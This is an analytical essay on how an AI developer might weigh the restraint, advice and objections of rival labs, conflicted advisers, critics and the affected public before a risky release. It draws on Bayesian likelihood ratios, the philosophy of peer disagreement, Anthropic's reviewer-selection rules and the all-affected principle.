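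A developer in this position can still consult a few people in confidence. Bostrom and colleagues describe a group of scientific journals that published two studies some thought could help in making biological weapons, then agreed to screen papers for such risks and seek outside advice before publishing them. Reviewers do not always need the dangerous details. A lab with a working attack on a cipher could prove it by decrypting a message the reviewers supplied, without revealing its method. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have done this if, as VandeHei reported, they had found weaknesses but not yet broken anything. They could still have asked outside experts questions that did not depend on the method, such as how long banks and hospitals would take to replace a vulnerable system.

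Actors that already know a secret can consult one another without increasing the number who could leak it. If Anthropic and OpenAI had found the same weaknesses in the internet, their researchers could have compared views on a pause without telling anyone new. If they had found different weaknesses, each company would have had to decide whether getting the other's opinion justified giving it a second way to attack the internet.

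## Actors with a stake in the answer

Anthropic and OpenAI could compare views on a pause in confidence, but they would still be competitors, and each would have to ask what the other stood to gain. The model of the unilateralist's curse leaves this out, because it assumes that every actor cares only about the step's value to everyone. One change is enough to add private interests. Let b be an actor's own gain from taking the step, in the same units as the step's value, and suppose the actor holds back only if its estimate plus b is below zero. If F is again the probability that an error is no larger than a given amount, the actor holds back from a step worth V with probability F(−V − b). The likelihood ratio of its restraint, comparing a step worth −1 with one worth +1, is then

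F(1 − b) / F(−1 − b)

The table shows the results when errors have a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows how much more likely the actor is to go ahead if the step is beneficial than if it is harmful.

| Private gain from acting | Holds back if the step is worth −1 | Holds back if the step is worth +1 | Ratio for harm if it holds back | Ratio for benefit if it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
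| −1 (acting costs it 1) | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 22 |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 22 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.13% | 118 | 1.2 |

An actor with a private gain of 1 goes ahead whenever it estimates a step's value at more than −1. It holds back from a step worth +1 only if it underestimates the value by more than 2, which rarely happens, so its restraint almost always means the step is harmful. But it goes ahead with half of the harmful steps, and with a private gain of 2 it goes ahead with 84% of them. A developer learns little from seeing such an actor proceed, because the actor would probably have proceeded anyway.

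These two effects have to balance on average. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, an essay about car advertisements, points out that nobody should expect new information to shift their estimate in a particular direction on average. Suppose a developer thinks a step is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial and watches an actor with a private gain of 1. In 26% of cases the actor holds back, and the probability of harm rises to 96%. In the other 74% it goes ahead, and the probability falls only to 34%. A developer that counted a rival's cancelled profitable launches as evidence, but ignored the launches that went ahead, would gradually become too cautious.

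The value of b depends on how much the stake sways the actor, which may have little to do with the amount of money involved. A company that ignores profit when it judges a release has a b of zero no matter how much it could earn, while a small grant may sway a researcher who has no other income.

### Advice against the adviser's bias

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational decision maker may do better with a biased adviser than a neutral one, even if biased advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. When an adviser who normally favours a policy unexpectedly recommends against it, a leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given.

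Suppose a developer thinks a step has a 10% chance of being harmful and plans to go ahead. An objection from a neutral adviser, with a ratio of 5.3, raises the probability to 37%, and the developer still goes ahead. Approval wouldn't change the plan either, so consulting the neutral adviser is pointless. An objection from an adviser with a private gain of 1 raises the probability to 71%, and the developer stops. In a thousand such decisions, 100 of them about harmful steps, the biased adviser would prevent 50 harmful steps and about 20 beneficial ones.

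A developer that starts out undecided should prefer the neutral adviser, because it will be wrong 16% of the time if it follows that adviser's verdict, compared with 26% for the biased one. In general, the adviser's bias should match the developer's starting opinion. For the developer that thinks harm is 10% likely, the ideal adviser has a private gain of about 1.1. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) reports much the same result in a model that builds on Calvert's, where the best adviser leans towards a project exactly as much as the policy maker does. The policy maker ignores the objections of an adviser who leans much less towards the project, because that adviser objects so readily, while an adviser who leans far enough towards it never objects.

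This is awkward for a developer with commercial motives, because the adviser best suited to its purposes would also want revenue and would object only when the harm outweighed the profit. If the developer wants to do what is best for everyone, it should choose an adviser whose leaning matches what the developer would think of the step if it ignored its own profit.

In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. If only one expert has an interest in the answer and the novice has no other evidence, it makes sense to trust the other. This applies when the interested expert says what you would expect given its interest. But a chip supplier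 that warns a customer against a large training run is risking a sale, so checking its interests gives the customer a reason to listen.

### When nobody knows the size of the stake

A developer can seldom be sure what an actor stands to gain. Suppose a rival holds back, and the developer thinks it equally likely that acting would have gained the rival 1 or cost it 1. The ratio is 22 in the first case and 2 in the second, but the combined ratio is only 2.8, well below their average and below the 5.3 of a neutral actor. This is because actors with a private reason to hold back hold back much more often, so the rival's restraint is a sign that it may have had one.

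As with the NSA's request, even slight doubt about what the rival stood to gain greatly lowers the ratio for its restraint. If the developer is 90% sure that the rival would have gained 1 by acting, and sees a 10% chance that it would have lost 1, that ratio falls from 22 to 7.8. The ratio for going ahead stays close to 2.

Asking actors to declare their interests should help, but it may not be enough. In *Biased advice*, Robertson (2011) found that disclosing an adviser's bias improved laypeople's decisions when an unbiased adviser was also available. Having an unbiased adviser mattered most, but laypeople were poor judges of when they needed one. A developer that learns of a conflict of interest should therefore get an unbiased second opinion instead of guessing how much to discount the first.

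### What each group stands to gain or lose

Labs have the most money at stake. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*), although Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. AI stocks fell in the week after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Because labs have these financial reasons to go ahead, a lab's restraint would be informative.

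Labs can also benefit from restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and a leader may welcome a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current positions. A reputation for caution also attracts staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates give this reason because they want the job.

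Academics rarely earn money from a release, but their research may depend on open weights, or on funding from a company that wants to release them. Grants for studying AI's dangers create the opposite incentive, since they last only as long as funders believe in the dangers. The effect of professional standing is harder to predict. The science journalist Cornelia Dean wrote in Undark that most scientists she knew would love to be the one who unravelled the worries about climate change, so a scientist's ambition does not always favour the accepted view. A junior researcher may still keep a surprising result quiet for fear of looking incompetent. In AI, where experts disagree widely about the danger, an academic can build a reputation either by warning of it or by disputing it.

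Safety organisations depend on donors who care about the danger from AI, and would lose much of their purpose if that danger turned out to be small. Endorsing a release may therefore go against their interests. But they also want access to unreleased models and good relations with the labs, which gives them reasons to soften criticism, and a donor whose wealth is in an AI company's shares gives them an indirect stake in that company.

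It can be hard to tell which of these interests is stronger. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not contain the risks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund wrote that their first reaction was rather negative. They became more positive on closer study, partly because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. If people in their position normally gain by defending strict commitments, their more positive view went against their interests and deserves extra weight. If they gain more from staying on good terms with Anthropic, it deserves less.

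Governments want the military and economic advantages of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that those who favour deregulation tend to justify it by the need to keep pace with China. Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. A slowdown could therefore hurt the whole economy, and voters tend to punish governments for that. Governments without leading labs have reason not to antagonise developers, because they could lose access to the best models. According to Kahn, the British government was assessing the damage it would suffer without the best American models, after the United States briefly restricted foreign access to one in June. But the American public takes a very negative view of AI, and a politician can win votes by opposing data centres. Caution from a defence ministry that wants the technology is therefore better evidence of danger than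 caution from a candidate campaigning against it.

A developer can benefit from opposite stakes by consulting actors on both sides. Suppose it asks a lab with a private gain of 1 and a safety organisation that would lose 1 by supporting the step, and their errors are independent. They agree half the time, and their agreement has a ratio of 43 whether they support or oppose the step. When they disagree, usually as their interests would predict, the developer learns nothing. Two neutral advisers would agree 73% of the time, but their agreement would have a ratio of only 28.

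### Would Amodei's plan cost Anthropic anything?

David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, has long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to protect the companies it should restrain. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported that Sacks attacked Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in October 2025, but judged Clark and Amodei sincere.

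Sacks made the charge again after Amodei published a plan for legislation on 30 November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the plan's main elements: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the labs, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next, and government authority to block training or releases. If these rules would help Anthropic against its competitors, the company had a reason to call for them whether or not AI is dangerous, so its call is weak evidence of danger.

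Sacks's best argument is that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a company that earned $100 million. Amodei had answered an earlier version of this charge in August. Kahn reported him as saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Such exemptions would protect start-ups, but not a well-funded rival just behind the frontier.

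The power to block releases could help Anthropic more. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece about Amodei's earlier proposals, counts restrictions on open models as the first pillar of the strategy. An open model could fail a safety test that an equally capable closed model would pass, because anyone can remove the open model's safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from such a test even if the test were entirely justified.

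Other parts of the plan seem to go against Anthropic's interests. The wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to the labs whose models are most useful for research, including Anthropic. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with the regulations. A company that wanted rules for its own protection would more likely ask for a single federal standard and immunity from lawsuits.

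In March 2026 Sacks allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but said that the result would be regulatory capture regardless, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site. That may be a good objection to the law. But a developer deciding how to weigh Amodei's warning needs to know how much less likely he would have been to propose these rules if it were safe to develop AI at full speed. The plan would have both good and bad effects on Anthropic, so it is reasonable to give even odds that the company would lose 1 or gain 1. By the earlier calculation, Amodei's call for restraint then has a ratio of about 2.8. To give it a ratio of 7.8, the developer would have to be 90% sure that the plan would hurt Anthropic.

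Sacks also has a stake. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* describes him as a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, and he says the rules would hurt smaller technology companies. His accusation is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, but anyone can check the argument about fixed costs without trusting the person who made it.

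A lab can remove much of the doubt by slowing down without asking for a law. Sacks demanded that Anthropic and OpenAI do this in September (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). VandeHei and Allen write that Anthropic has since confirmed pushing back its release schedule and delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks. If the delay carries through to release, Anthropic will lose 42 days in a market where the best open-weight model trails by about 93.

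The delay puts no burden on rivals, so it is better evidence than an essay that calls for rules. It should still count for less than the full 22. Anthropic may hope the delay will win support for the legislation, and a company can have ordinary reasons to start training late, such as a shortage of chips. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's record closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. He also thinks circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

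### Reviewers with nothing to gain

A developer could try to avoid these calculations by consulting only people with no stake. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains how the company will choose outsiders to review its risk reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. It sets three requirements:

- Reviewers must have significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and should know how such tests can mislead.
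- They must have incentives to be candid. Anthropic gives the example of excluding teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies".
- They must have no conflict of interest. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Nor may the individual reviewers or their superiors, who also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

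Anthropic makes the selection, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of its directors, must approve it.

This screening could miss several stakes. A firm that earned 80% of its income from AI labs could pass because it would not depend on them entirely. The minimum rule on financial interests covers shares in Anthropic but does not mention shares in OpenAI, and a reviewer who owned those might profit from a damning review of Anthropic. A reviewer who hopes to be invited again also has a reason to please the company that sends the invitation.

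Anthropic has to commission a full review only if a report covers models that could automate AI research and omits information an outside researcher would consider important. The trust can also request one. Williams and Freund criticised similarly narrow conditions in version 3.0, saying they would leave Anthropic mostly "grading its own homework". The company admits that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. This is unsurprising, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the labs or under contract to them.

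Screening out every stake would therefore remove a great deal of knowledge. The model can be used to estimate roughly when that is worth doing. Suppose a developer starts out undecided and follows one adviser's verdict. An insider with a typical error of 1 and a private gain of 1 will be wrong 26% of the time. A neutral outsider does better only if their typical error is below about 1.6. With a typical error of 3, the outsider would be wrong 37% of the time. But if the insider's private gain is 2, the insider is wrong 42% of the time, and even the outsider with a typical error of 3 is the better choice.

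Park and Squintani (2024) analyse the same trade-off for a leader who can consult an adviser with similar aims, one who is more biased but better informed, or both. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a study of how officials advise politicians, finds that the more competent adviser gives less informative advice in many important circumstances. A developer therefore cannot assume that the most knowledgeable person will share the most information.

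It can, however, take evidence from interested people and leave the verdict to others. A test result that an outsider can reproduce is equally good evidence whoever ran the test first. Anthropic's procedure partly does this. The company gives reviewers a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions, expects to answer their questions, and lets them publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential details. If it wants those reviews to persuade the public, Letterie and Swank's model suggests choosing reviewers more sceptical than itself, because a policy maker who must win over doubters does best with an adviser closer to the doubters' view.

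The reviewers would still be working from a report that Anthropic wrote, and an outsider may not notice what is missing. Engineers at a competing lab probably would, because they know which tests tend to fail and have a strong incentive to find fault. That incentive disqualifies them as judges, but a neutral reviewer could ask them what to look for, put their questions to Anthropic, and check the answers independently.

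## Dismissing actors because they disagree

A developer can find out whether an actor is accurate, well informed or self-interested without knowing what the actor thinks of a particular release. But it may also judge the actor by that opinion. For example, a developer might study its model and conclude that a release would be safe, while a critic calls the release dangerous. The developer then infers that the critic is wrong, that people who get such questions wrong are poor judges, and that it need not count the critic when deciding whether to defer.

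Suppose the developer's own tests make it 90% sure that the release is beneficial, and the critic has been right in 80% of comparable cases. If their errors are independent, the critic's objection has a likelihood ratio of 4 and lowers the developer's confidence to 69%. The developer can still think the critic is probably wrong this time, but it cannot use that opinion to lower the 80%. If it used its 90% confidence to set the critic's accuracy at 10%, the objection would raise its confidence to 99%, because it would have counted its own tests twice and ignored the critic's judgement.

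### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen sets out a principle, which he calls Independence, against dismissing people because they disagree. Under this principle, I should assess how far to trust another person's view "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". In his example, two friends with equally good records work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. The friend who got $43 cannot use that answer as grounds for concluding that the other made a mistake, and should now think the two answers about equally likely to be correct.

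Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes two equally good judges who watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about the winner. If, in each disagreement, one judge is 70% confident of being right, that judge will gradually become sure of having the better record without ever learning who won. A developer that was 70% confident of being right in each of 20 independent disagreements with a critic about releases would be 95% sure that it had been right in most of them, even if nobody had checked any.

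The principle still lets people use facts about how they reasoned. Suppose the friend who got $43 had checked the sum repeatedly on paper and with a calculator, and the other claimed to have done the same. Two people that careful rarely disagree, so something odd must have happened. The first friend knows she is sober and not joking, but cannot be as sure about the other, so she can stay fairly confident in her answer. Christensen points out that she could have worked out this argument before seeing the bill.

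One test of a developer's reason for discounting a critic is whether the developer could have written it down before knowing what either of them would conclude. "The critic tested an early version without the final safeguards" passes this test, but "the critic exaggerates how easily safeguards fail" does not if that is what the two disagree about.

The developer can also use its evidence to judge how reliable a critic is likely to be. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines a friend who is bad at sums with 7s in them, and a bill that contains three. The 7s are a good reason to doubt the friend's answer, whatever the right answer is. Similarly, when the evidence is mostly statistical, a developer could give less weight to a critic with a record of misreading statistics.

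Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that the principle is still too strict. In his example, a new tenant keeps receiving letters for Adams, who has moved out, while a postal worker who sorts the letters believes that Adams still lives there. The tenant can obviously dismiss the postal worker's opinion, but Lord finds it bizarre that the principle would let the tenant cite having more evidence but not the evidence itself. He concludes that Independence is false as a general rule. A version limited to disagreements between equals escapes his counterexamples, though he doubts that version too.

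Whoever is right about the tenant, a developer can discount a critic who has not seen a decisive test result. It can also show the critic the result. If the critic still objects, the developer can no longer discount the objection on the grounds that the critic hasn't seen the result.

### Disagreeing about everything at once

Philosophers call someone your epistemic peer on a question if they are as good a judge of it as you are. Kelly (2005), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, uses the term in the usual way, for people who know the same evidence and arguments and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Elga's definition considers only the chance of error. Someone is your peer on a claim if, before thinking the claim through, you expect that the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. An honest, brilliant and well-informed person can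 fail to be your peer in this sense.

Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have already discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of this. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it, and does not count her as a peer.

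Elga argues that if Ann set aside the whole cluster of questions, too little would remain for her to have any definite opinion of Beth's judgement. Similarly, people can say what they would think of Jennifer Lopez if they ignored the tabloids, but not if they ignored the existence of the Earth.

Suppose an AI lab is deciding whether to let a new model run most of the research on its successor. The lab thinks AI able to outperform all its researchers is ten years away, that current methods of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) will keep working, and that everyone is safer if a careful company leads the race. A critic of the lab expects such AI within two years, thinks the methods will fail, and believes that racing makes every company careless. So the lab expects the critic to be wrong about the new question before considering it.

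Elga's argument would let the lab deny that the critic is a peer, but the lab would still have to count the critic's objection. On his view, people should defer to an adviser in proportion to how likely they had thought the adviser would be to be right in a disagreement. If the lab expected the critic to be right in 30% of their disagreements, an objection leaves a 30% chance that the step is harmful. That chance is enough reason not to take the step if the harm would be three times as large as the benefit.

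The lab also knows more about the critic than Elga's argument suggests. Christensen doubts that Ann would have no opinion of Beth left, since she still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Similarly, the lab may know that the critic found real flaws in earlier models. Christensen accepts that people need some way to dismiss a stranger in a foil hat who says that Elvis appeared in a waffle and that nearly everyone else is deluded. He suggests that people should move towards another person's view only as far as they have independent reason to think that person a good judge. Wider disagreement leaves less independent evidence, so the pressure to move usually weakens gradually rather than vanishing at some point. Even if the lab has no proof that the critic is a peer, it may also have no proof that it is the better judge. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*,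 on the philosopher Jonathan Matheson's work, notes that in everyday disputes it is often unclear who is better placed.

The less sure the lab can be of its own answers, the less it should count the earlier disagreements against the critic. Suppose the two disagree on three yes-or-no questions, about timelines, alignment and racing. Good judges get about 80% of such questions right and poor judges about 40%, errors are independent, and the lab and the critic each start with a 50% chance of being a good judge. If the lab assumes that its own three answers are correct, the chance that the critic is a good judge falls to 4%. If the lab allows that either of them could be mistaken, the chance falls only to 42%, for both of them.

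A long run of disagreements can discredit one side if the other has independent grounds for trusting itself. Christensen imagines someone who owns an almanac from a reliable publisher that is right 98% of the time. Nearly all other almanacs are equally good, but one in a hundred is almost always wrong. If a stranger's almanac contradicts the owner's on one yes-or-no fact, the chance that the owner's is right about it falls to about 60%. If it contradicts the owner's on 17 facts in a row, the stranger's almanac is almost certainly a bad one, and the owner can trust their own again. A lab could reason this way about a critic who disputed everything if it had a long record of accurate forecasts, but not if it had only its own confidence.

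Some of the disagreements between the lab and the critic are also easier to separate from their other views than Ann and Beth's dispute is. Elga contrasts abortion with a long multiplication, where a person's politics doesn't indicate how accurate they are. Whether outsiders can strip a model's safeguards within a week is closer to the multiplication. People in AI don't hold their views as a package, either. Coxon and Hubinger, for example, largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic.

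Elga anticipates the complaint that his view is "ostrich-like" because people would defer mostly to those who already think as they do. He answers that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments, and that few people share every opinion of their camp, so there will often be a near-peer who disagrees. This answer helps with moderate critics, but much less with those who reject a lab's whole outlook, and they may be the only people likely to notice a mistake that runs throughout it. A lab that hires people who share its outlook would find almost all its peers agreeing with it, and its critics could ignore the lab on the same grounds. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* argues that someone who can dismiss a colleague's opinion so easily has no reason to seek further evidence or better methods.

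### When one side has simply reasoned better

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, a sequel to the 2005 paper, Kelly argues that Elga's approach gives too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that a claim is true. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, and an equally capable person says 80%. Kelly thinks they should settle below 50%, because the evidence still counts after they have compared opinions. Two people also cannot make a bad estimate reasonable by agreeing on it. If two labs had test results that supported a 20% chance of disaster, and one said 1% and the other 3%, a compromise of 2% would still be unreasonably low.

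Kelly would let a member of a seminar stop regarding another member as a peer after hearing that member give weak replies to objections for a term, as long as the replies really were weak. But he does not think good reasoning entitles anyone to ignore dissent. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less confident if every colleague who checks it calls it invalid.

Christensen replies that people cannot take disagreement seriously while counting their own reasoning at full strength. If the $43 calculation is correct, no other answer is possible, so nothing a friend said could weigh against it. People have to set the calculation partly aside to consider that they might have made a mistake.

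Kelly also holds that the person who has judged the evidence correctly is typically better justified in thinking they have. Even if that is true, a lab cannot safely use it as a rule, because a lab that has judged the evidence badly may feel just as certain. It can instead give both sides' arguments to someone who has not taken a position. If the critic's case depends on a test with a programming error, an outside engineer can find the error, which gives the lab a better reason to discount the objection than disliking its conclusion.

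### Trusting one's own circle

The opposite mistake is to give people extra weight because they agree. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. If a student holds a view because a teacher held it, the student's agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion, even if the teacher was right.

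The economist Philip Trammell has asked when members of a community may reasonably trust one another more than they trust outsiders. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and includes many AI safety researchers. He had usually thought they should not, because social movements and academic disciplines so often become echo chambers. But the movement seemed to have been ahead of most people on Covid and AI, so he looked for a rule that would allow its members this extra trust without allowing it to every group that thinks highly of its own judgement.

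Trammell points out that a lasting disagreement cannot be explained entirely by one side's failure to study the arguments, though people often defend their own side this way. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot knowingly disagree if they started from the same assumptions, both reason perfectly, and each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Even if they had seen different evidence, each would treat the other's opinion as further evidence and adjust until they agreed. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has studied the dangers of AI much less than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about them for decades. But Zuckerberg can see what Yudkowsky thinks and is still unconvinced, and Trammell counts that as evidence too.

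Under Trammell's rule, the right response to a group's unusual view depends on how the group came to hold it. If its members began with ordinary opinions and changed them because of something they learned, an observer who knows this should adjust towards the group's view. If their opinions were unusual from the start, the observer should adjust back towards the view everyone else holds.

In his example, half the people in a population are sceptics, who start by giving a claim a 33% chance, and half are enthusiasts, who start by giving it 50%. A researcher from this population investigates. There is a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies raising anyone's estimate by 17 percentage points, a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies lowering it by as much, and an 80% chance of finding nothing. Afterwards the researcher gives the claim a 50% chance. The researcher could be a sceptic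 who found evidence for the claim or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely.

| What the observer knows | New estimate of a sceptical observer | New estimate of an enthusiastic observer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the researcher's final estimate | 35% | 52% |
| The researcher began as a sceptic | 50% | 67% |
| The researcher began as an enthusiast | 33% | 50% |

One reader of Trammell's essay asked about a group that was unusual from the start but has often turned out to be right, such as people who have always taken science-fiction scenarios seriously. Trammell answered that outsiders can see the group's record too, so insiders need some further reason to give it more weight than outsiders do. Another reader pointed out that a group may start from unusual values, such as caring equally about people whenever they live, and that it is less obvious that anyone should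 revise values because others disagree. Trammell leaned towards treating values like beliefs. A third reader warned that members may defer to one another in cycles, making a view look widely held when few people have examined it.

One objection to deferring was about how to average estimates. Suppose a lab sees a 1% chance of a harm of size 10, and a critic sees a 50% chance of a harm of size 100. Averaging the probabilities and the sizes separately gives an expected harm of about 14, while averaging the two expected harms, 0.1 and 50, gives about 25. Trammell replied that ordinary probability can handle cases where an outcome's chance and value are correlated. A developer that gives both views equal weight should therefore average their expected harms, because averaging the probabilities and sizes separately understates the danger by nearly half.

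To apply the rule to its own staff, a lab would need to know what they thought when they arrived. Suppose outside experts put the chance of serious harm from a kind of release at 15%, and the lab's staff put it at 5%. If the staff said 5% on their first day, the lab should move towards the outsiders. If they arrived at 15% and lowered their estimate after running tests, their view deserves more weight. But they may have picked up the lower estimate from colleagues, as Cohen's fellow students picked up their views from their teachers. The lab could check whether those who ran the tests changed their minds more than those who only heard about the tests.

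Under the rule, a developer should give more weight to people in the AI safety community whose worry came from something they learned. Leahy planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but decided against it after talking to researchers, so his change of mind is better evidence about whether to publish than the opinion of someone who had always opposed it. The views of people who were worried before they joined the community are harder to interpret because those people are a self-selected group.

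Trammell warns that anyone who claims to know something outsiders do not must explain why outsiders have not bothered to find it out. A lab can easily explain this for confidential test results, but not for the argument that a careful company should lead the race, because anyone can read that argument. Safety researchers have the same problem with arguments that have been public for years.

### Fixing the list in advance

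The simplest protection is to choose the actors and their weights before asking any of them for a verdict. Small changes made afterwards can decide the result. Suppose three actors approve a release and two object. Each is right 70% of the time, except for one objector who is right 90% of the time. With the logarithmic weights described earlier, the objectors win by 3.04 to 2.54. If the developer then lowers its estimate for the stronger objector to 80%, the objectors' total falls to 2.23 and the release goes ahead.

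The developer can write exceptions into the list in advance, such as halving the weight of anyone who has not tested the final version. Elga's view allows for this because it weights advisers by how reliable one expected them to be in the circumstances that actually arose. But a fixed list does not prevent the developer from dismissing people for disagreeing if it can guess their verdicts when it sets the weights. Ann would have given Beth a low weight before either had thought about abortion, and a lab already knows roughly what its best-known critics will say.

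An AI developer could ask an outsider to decide how much each actor's restraint should count, based on descriptions of the actor's record, experience and access to evidence, with names and opinions removed. But in a small field the outsider may recognise people anyway, and whoever writes the descriptions can leave out a critic's best work.

If a developer wants to exclude someone after seeing the verdicts, it can ask whether it would exclude a supporter for the same reason. This check detects bias when a developer rejects critics for never having trained large models but keeps supporters who haven't either. It doesn't detect the problem when a developer applies a standard evenly but the standard mostly excludes one side, as a test of safety vocabulary would have done in Field's survey.

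The developer can work out its decision with and without each actor it is tempted to exclude. If the decision stays the same, the developer doesn't need to settle whether that actor has good judgment. If excluding an actor reverses the decision, someone other than the developer should decide whether to exclude them. This test can miss a group of critics who would change the decision together but not individually, and it leaves out anyone the developer never thought to ask.

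## The public and others who bear the risk

A release could harm millions of people who have no model or test results and do not advise any developer. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which two of three capable actors favour a step that almost all of the millions of people affected think harmful. The step would pass by two votes to one if only the capable actors voted, but it would fail overwhelmingly if everyone affected could vote.

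One reason to hold the wider vote is that the millions may be right, but their numbers add little evidence. If they have read the same news and none of them has seen the test results, their errors might have a correlation of 0.3. A million of them would then count as about 3.3 independent judges under the formula for the effective number, and so would a hundred. The three capable actors could reasonably give more weight to their own tests.

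The moral reason for counting the millions doesn't shrink in this way, because each of them is another person who would bear a risk that someone else chose. It would hold even if a developer could prove that a step would do more good than harm. The developer would then no longer need anyone's estimate, but the people who stood to lose could still object that nobody had asked them.

People can also vote on how a step would affect them rather than on its value to everyone. Suppose a step benefits each of 100,000 people by 10 and harms each of a million others by 0.5. Its net benefit is 500,000, but if people vote for their own interests, 91% will vote against it, and none of them will have made a mistake. A developer that treated this vote as evidence of the step's overall value would wrongly conclude that the step was harmful. The developer should ask people whether the step would be good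 for everyone if it wants evidence of overall value, and what the step would do to them if it wants to know who has a complaint.

### The all-affected principle

Political theorists use the term "all-affected principle" for the moral idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the law code of the emperor Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a modern version that covered only governments, but many theorists now apply the principle to companies and even individuals. Fung and Gray illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Neither the libertarian state government nor the dysfunctional federal government stops him, and people in countries that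 would suffer worse storms cannot vote for either.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone a government has authority over. Under this principle, the public would have a claim only on the governments that regulate an AI developer, and no direct claim on the developer, because it has no authority over anyone outside the company.

Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the all-affected principle is difficult to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Criminals may use the model against small businesses if it does, but nothing changes for those businesses if it keeps the weights private. If only people whose situation the decision changes get a vote, the owners of those businesses would get one only if the weights were published. The developer would therefore need to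 know the outcome before it could determine who should vote.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone the decision could possibly affect. The money and staff behind a release could have gone to countless other projects, each of which would have affected somebody, so his solution includes almost everyone. Goodin accepts this and would, at least in principle, give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

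Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that people turned to the principle to decide where to draw boundaries, but Goodin's version sets none. Even if a worldwide vote is impossible, a vote in one country is not necessarily the next best option. A referendum in China on Kimi K3 would have consulted vastly more people than a vote among developers, but it would still have left out most of those the release put at risk.

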